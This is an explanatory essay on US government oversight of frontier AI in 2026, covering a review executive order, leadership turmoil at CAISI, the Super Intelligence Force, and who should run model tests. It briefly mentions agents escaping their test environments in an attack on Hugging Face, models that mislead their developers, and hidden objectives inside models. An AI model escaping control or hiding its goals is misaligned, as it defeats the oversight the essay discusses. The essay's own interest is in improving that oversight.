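On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a federal review of new models. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process runs like this:

1. Officials build a classified set of tests of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
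3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early.

Secret tests are harder for developers to train on, so a good score means more, but outsiders can't find mistakes in them. The NSA has expertise in hacking, but the order's tests don't cover biological weapons or a model that misleads its own developer.

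The length of access was in dispute. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, says a May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. Fourteen days would have allowed only the AI Security Institute's lightest round of tests, while 30 allows one fairly thorough round but probably not a second after the developer fixes a fault.

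The order describes the review as voluntary and says nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. But that same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* describes the models as blocked for nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The department presumably used its powers over exports, since the executive order gave it no power to block a release.

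Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, concluded that the review amounted to an involuntary licensing system. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that OpenAI also appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He objected mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The post is commentary, and its opening disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views suggests that Ball has a connection to the company, which has a stake in the matter.

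His complaint is still strong. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't design its safeguards to meet it, and a court can't easily tell whether an official has treated two companies alike. He was too pessimistic in expecting the government to refuse every request, since Lutnick restored Anthropic's models within weeks. But a company that gets its model back after private talks with a minister learns little about how to get the next one approved.

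### The removal of CAISI's director

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher, to run CAISI and removed him after four days. The Associated Press confirms that the director lost the job within days. The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the government over its refusal to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted it in February.

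A director who used to work for Anthropic has a potential conflict of interest. He could sell any shares and step aside from decisions about the company, but stepping aside would be awkward because Anthropic is one of the few developers whose models CAISI most needs to test.

But the administration hasn't applied a general rule against industry ties. According to Ball, the same man had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports mention only Anthropic as the problem. Officials seem to have worried more about ties to a company they were fighting than about industry ties in general.

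His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had long experience managing government research. He resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, though an official said everyone had understood the job to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent institute, has been CAISI's acting director since then.

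CAISI also lost much of its public role. Ball cites reports that its staff were under orders to stop work for part of the spring and couldn't talk to other agencies. By August, it had stopped publishing its assessments of models, and members of Congress were asking why. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account by The Information that three of its senior officials were to report to White House officials Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Two former officials later told Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

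### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The force must coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's proper role.

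Clayton has no background in the tech industry, as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes. He was a corporate lawyer for more than two decades and helped set up his firm's cybersecurity practice. He then chaired the SEC, which brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his term, according to the official biography cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The SEC also supervises the board that inspects financial auditors, so he has seen firsthand the problem of overseeing inspectors. His record suggests that he could run a regulator of powerful companies, but not that he could judge the quality of tests of AI models.

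The force's other leaders don't obviously fill that gap. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was an Uber executive. Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. They could get technical advice from CAISI's staff, but it would help only if they listened to it.

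The Super Intelligence Force has no new legal powers. Its charter calls for it to recommend better federal responses to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

### The case for political control

Deciding whether to release a model can involve public safety, the economy and competition with China at the same time. Commerce officials, intelligence agencies and prosecutors will weigh these concerns differently, and somebody has to settle their disagreements. It's reasonable for that person to answer to an elected president, whom voters can blame. A testing body close to the president may also get more attention and money, as some people told the Associated Press, and CAISI could use both.

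The main danger is that politicians will influence the test results as well as the decision. Clayton's job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI, and he has said that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with that job has a reason to dislike a finding that supports a three-month delay, and testers who report to him will know it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, says that treating AI safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

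In December, after the task force met the AI companies, CNA reported, the White House said they had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The assessment may well be right, but it is a technical judgment, and the public heard it from politicians and the companies concerned while the government's own testing body wasn't publishing.

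A fair compromise would let political officials decide whether to release a model, but not edit the evidence. Career staff would write the findings and send them to Congress, classified where necessary, before the officials decided. If an official then allowed a dangerous release, lawmakers could see what that official had known.

### Political appointees and career officials as managers

David Lewis, an American political scientist, compared political appointees with career managers in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace political patronage with competitive exams in federal hiring.

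Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Lewis compared the scores of several hundred programmes and found that those run by political appointees scored about five points lower than those run by career civil servants, after allowing for differences between the programmes. The gap is modest, roughly a third of the range of scores graded "moderately effective".

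The gap probably arose because career managers had worked longer in the bureau they ran and stayed longer in the job, both of which were associated with better scores. Appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with better scores. On that evidence, CAISI's rapid turnover of directors was probably harmful whoever they were, because none of them had time to learn the job.

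Lewis couldn't assign managers at random. Presidents may send appointees to the most troubled or controversial programmes, which would lower the scores through no fault of the appointees. The scores came from an office that worked for the president, and some of the questions called for opinion. So the study gives some support for putting career officials in charge of testing. But a well-run programme can pursue a bad policy, so the study isn't evidence about who should set the acceptable level of risk.

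### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Career staff and strong legal powers don't help much if a regulator can no longer judge what it approves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had experienced engineers and could refuse to certify any airliner. But it has never had enough people to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf.

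Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. During development, the company made MCAS much stronger and let it operate at lower speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An international group of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, or been involved enough, to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did the checking reported feeling undue pressure, according to a 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee.

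In a 2021 legal agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Better engineers at the FAA might still have missed the problem if they had relied on what Boeing told them. Engineers who tested the final software themselves would have had a better chance of finding it.

Even good analysis didn't guarantee action. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

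AI regulators, like aviation regulators, face a temptation to delegate testing to the companies they oversee. A developer can change a model after an evaluator has tested it, much as Boeing changed the 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, and a small agency may have to rely on the developer's description of the change. An agency can safely delegate a test only if its own staff could repeat it and recognise a bad result.

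### Which tests governments should run

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if AI companies run their own tests and hire their own evaluators. Stein and colleagues offer the most detailed answer, based on their comparison of nine audit regimes. The regimes covered airliners, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity.

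The paper scores each industry on its risks and audit conditions using rough indicators, such as national risk registers for possible harm, and compares the scores with how involved public bodies were. Governments also tended to be more involved where a few companies dominated the industry, as they do in frontier AI. The paper then assesses how critical each kind of audit is, who has or could acquire the necessary staff, skills and access, and which auditor fits best.

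The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in testing, especially in tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could do more of the tests that only involve sending a model messages and reading its replies, along with audits of a company's management and security.

The paper's argument about security audits looks less convincing after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack harmed outsiders, and the details of how the agents escaped are sensitive. By the paper's reasoning, those are grounds for a government to check the test environments of the most capable models directly.

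Somebody also has to write the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

| Who develops the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence and access to secrets | Expensive, and does little to build up outside expertise |
| The institute with contracted experts | Adds rare skills | Takes time to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | Freedom to try new methods | Harder for officials to check quality |
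| The AI company | Knows the model and has full access | Conflict of interest |

They propose nine criteria for choosing among these. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary skills are, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how much the test's developer gains from preventing the harm. The rest concern the method, including how much access to the model it needs and what it costs to develop. A government would first use the criteria to rule out anyone who couldn't do the job, then choose the most suitable of the rest.

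The criteria can favour different overseers. A test for help with nuclear weapons should clearly come from a government, because it involves secrets. After the Hugging Face attack, urgency favoured outsiders, and METR had people at OpenAI about a week after the company disclosed the incident. A test that looks for hidden objectives inside a model needs deep access, so the developer's own researchers may be the best people to invent it, but they shouldn't be the only ones to run it.

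Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent but industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could probably pay engineers much better than CAISI can, which would ease the shortage of experts, but it would also be more likely to be captured by the companies it oversees. The SEC supervises FINRA and can overrule it. An AI version would also need a government supervisor, with enough skilled staff to rerun a random sample of the body's tests.
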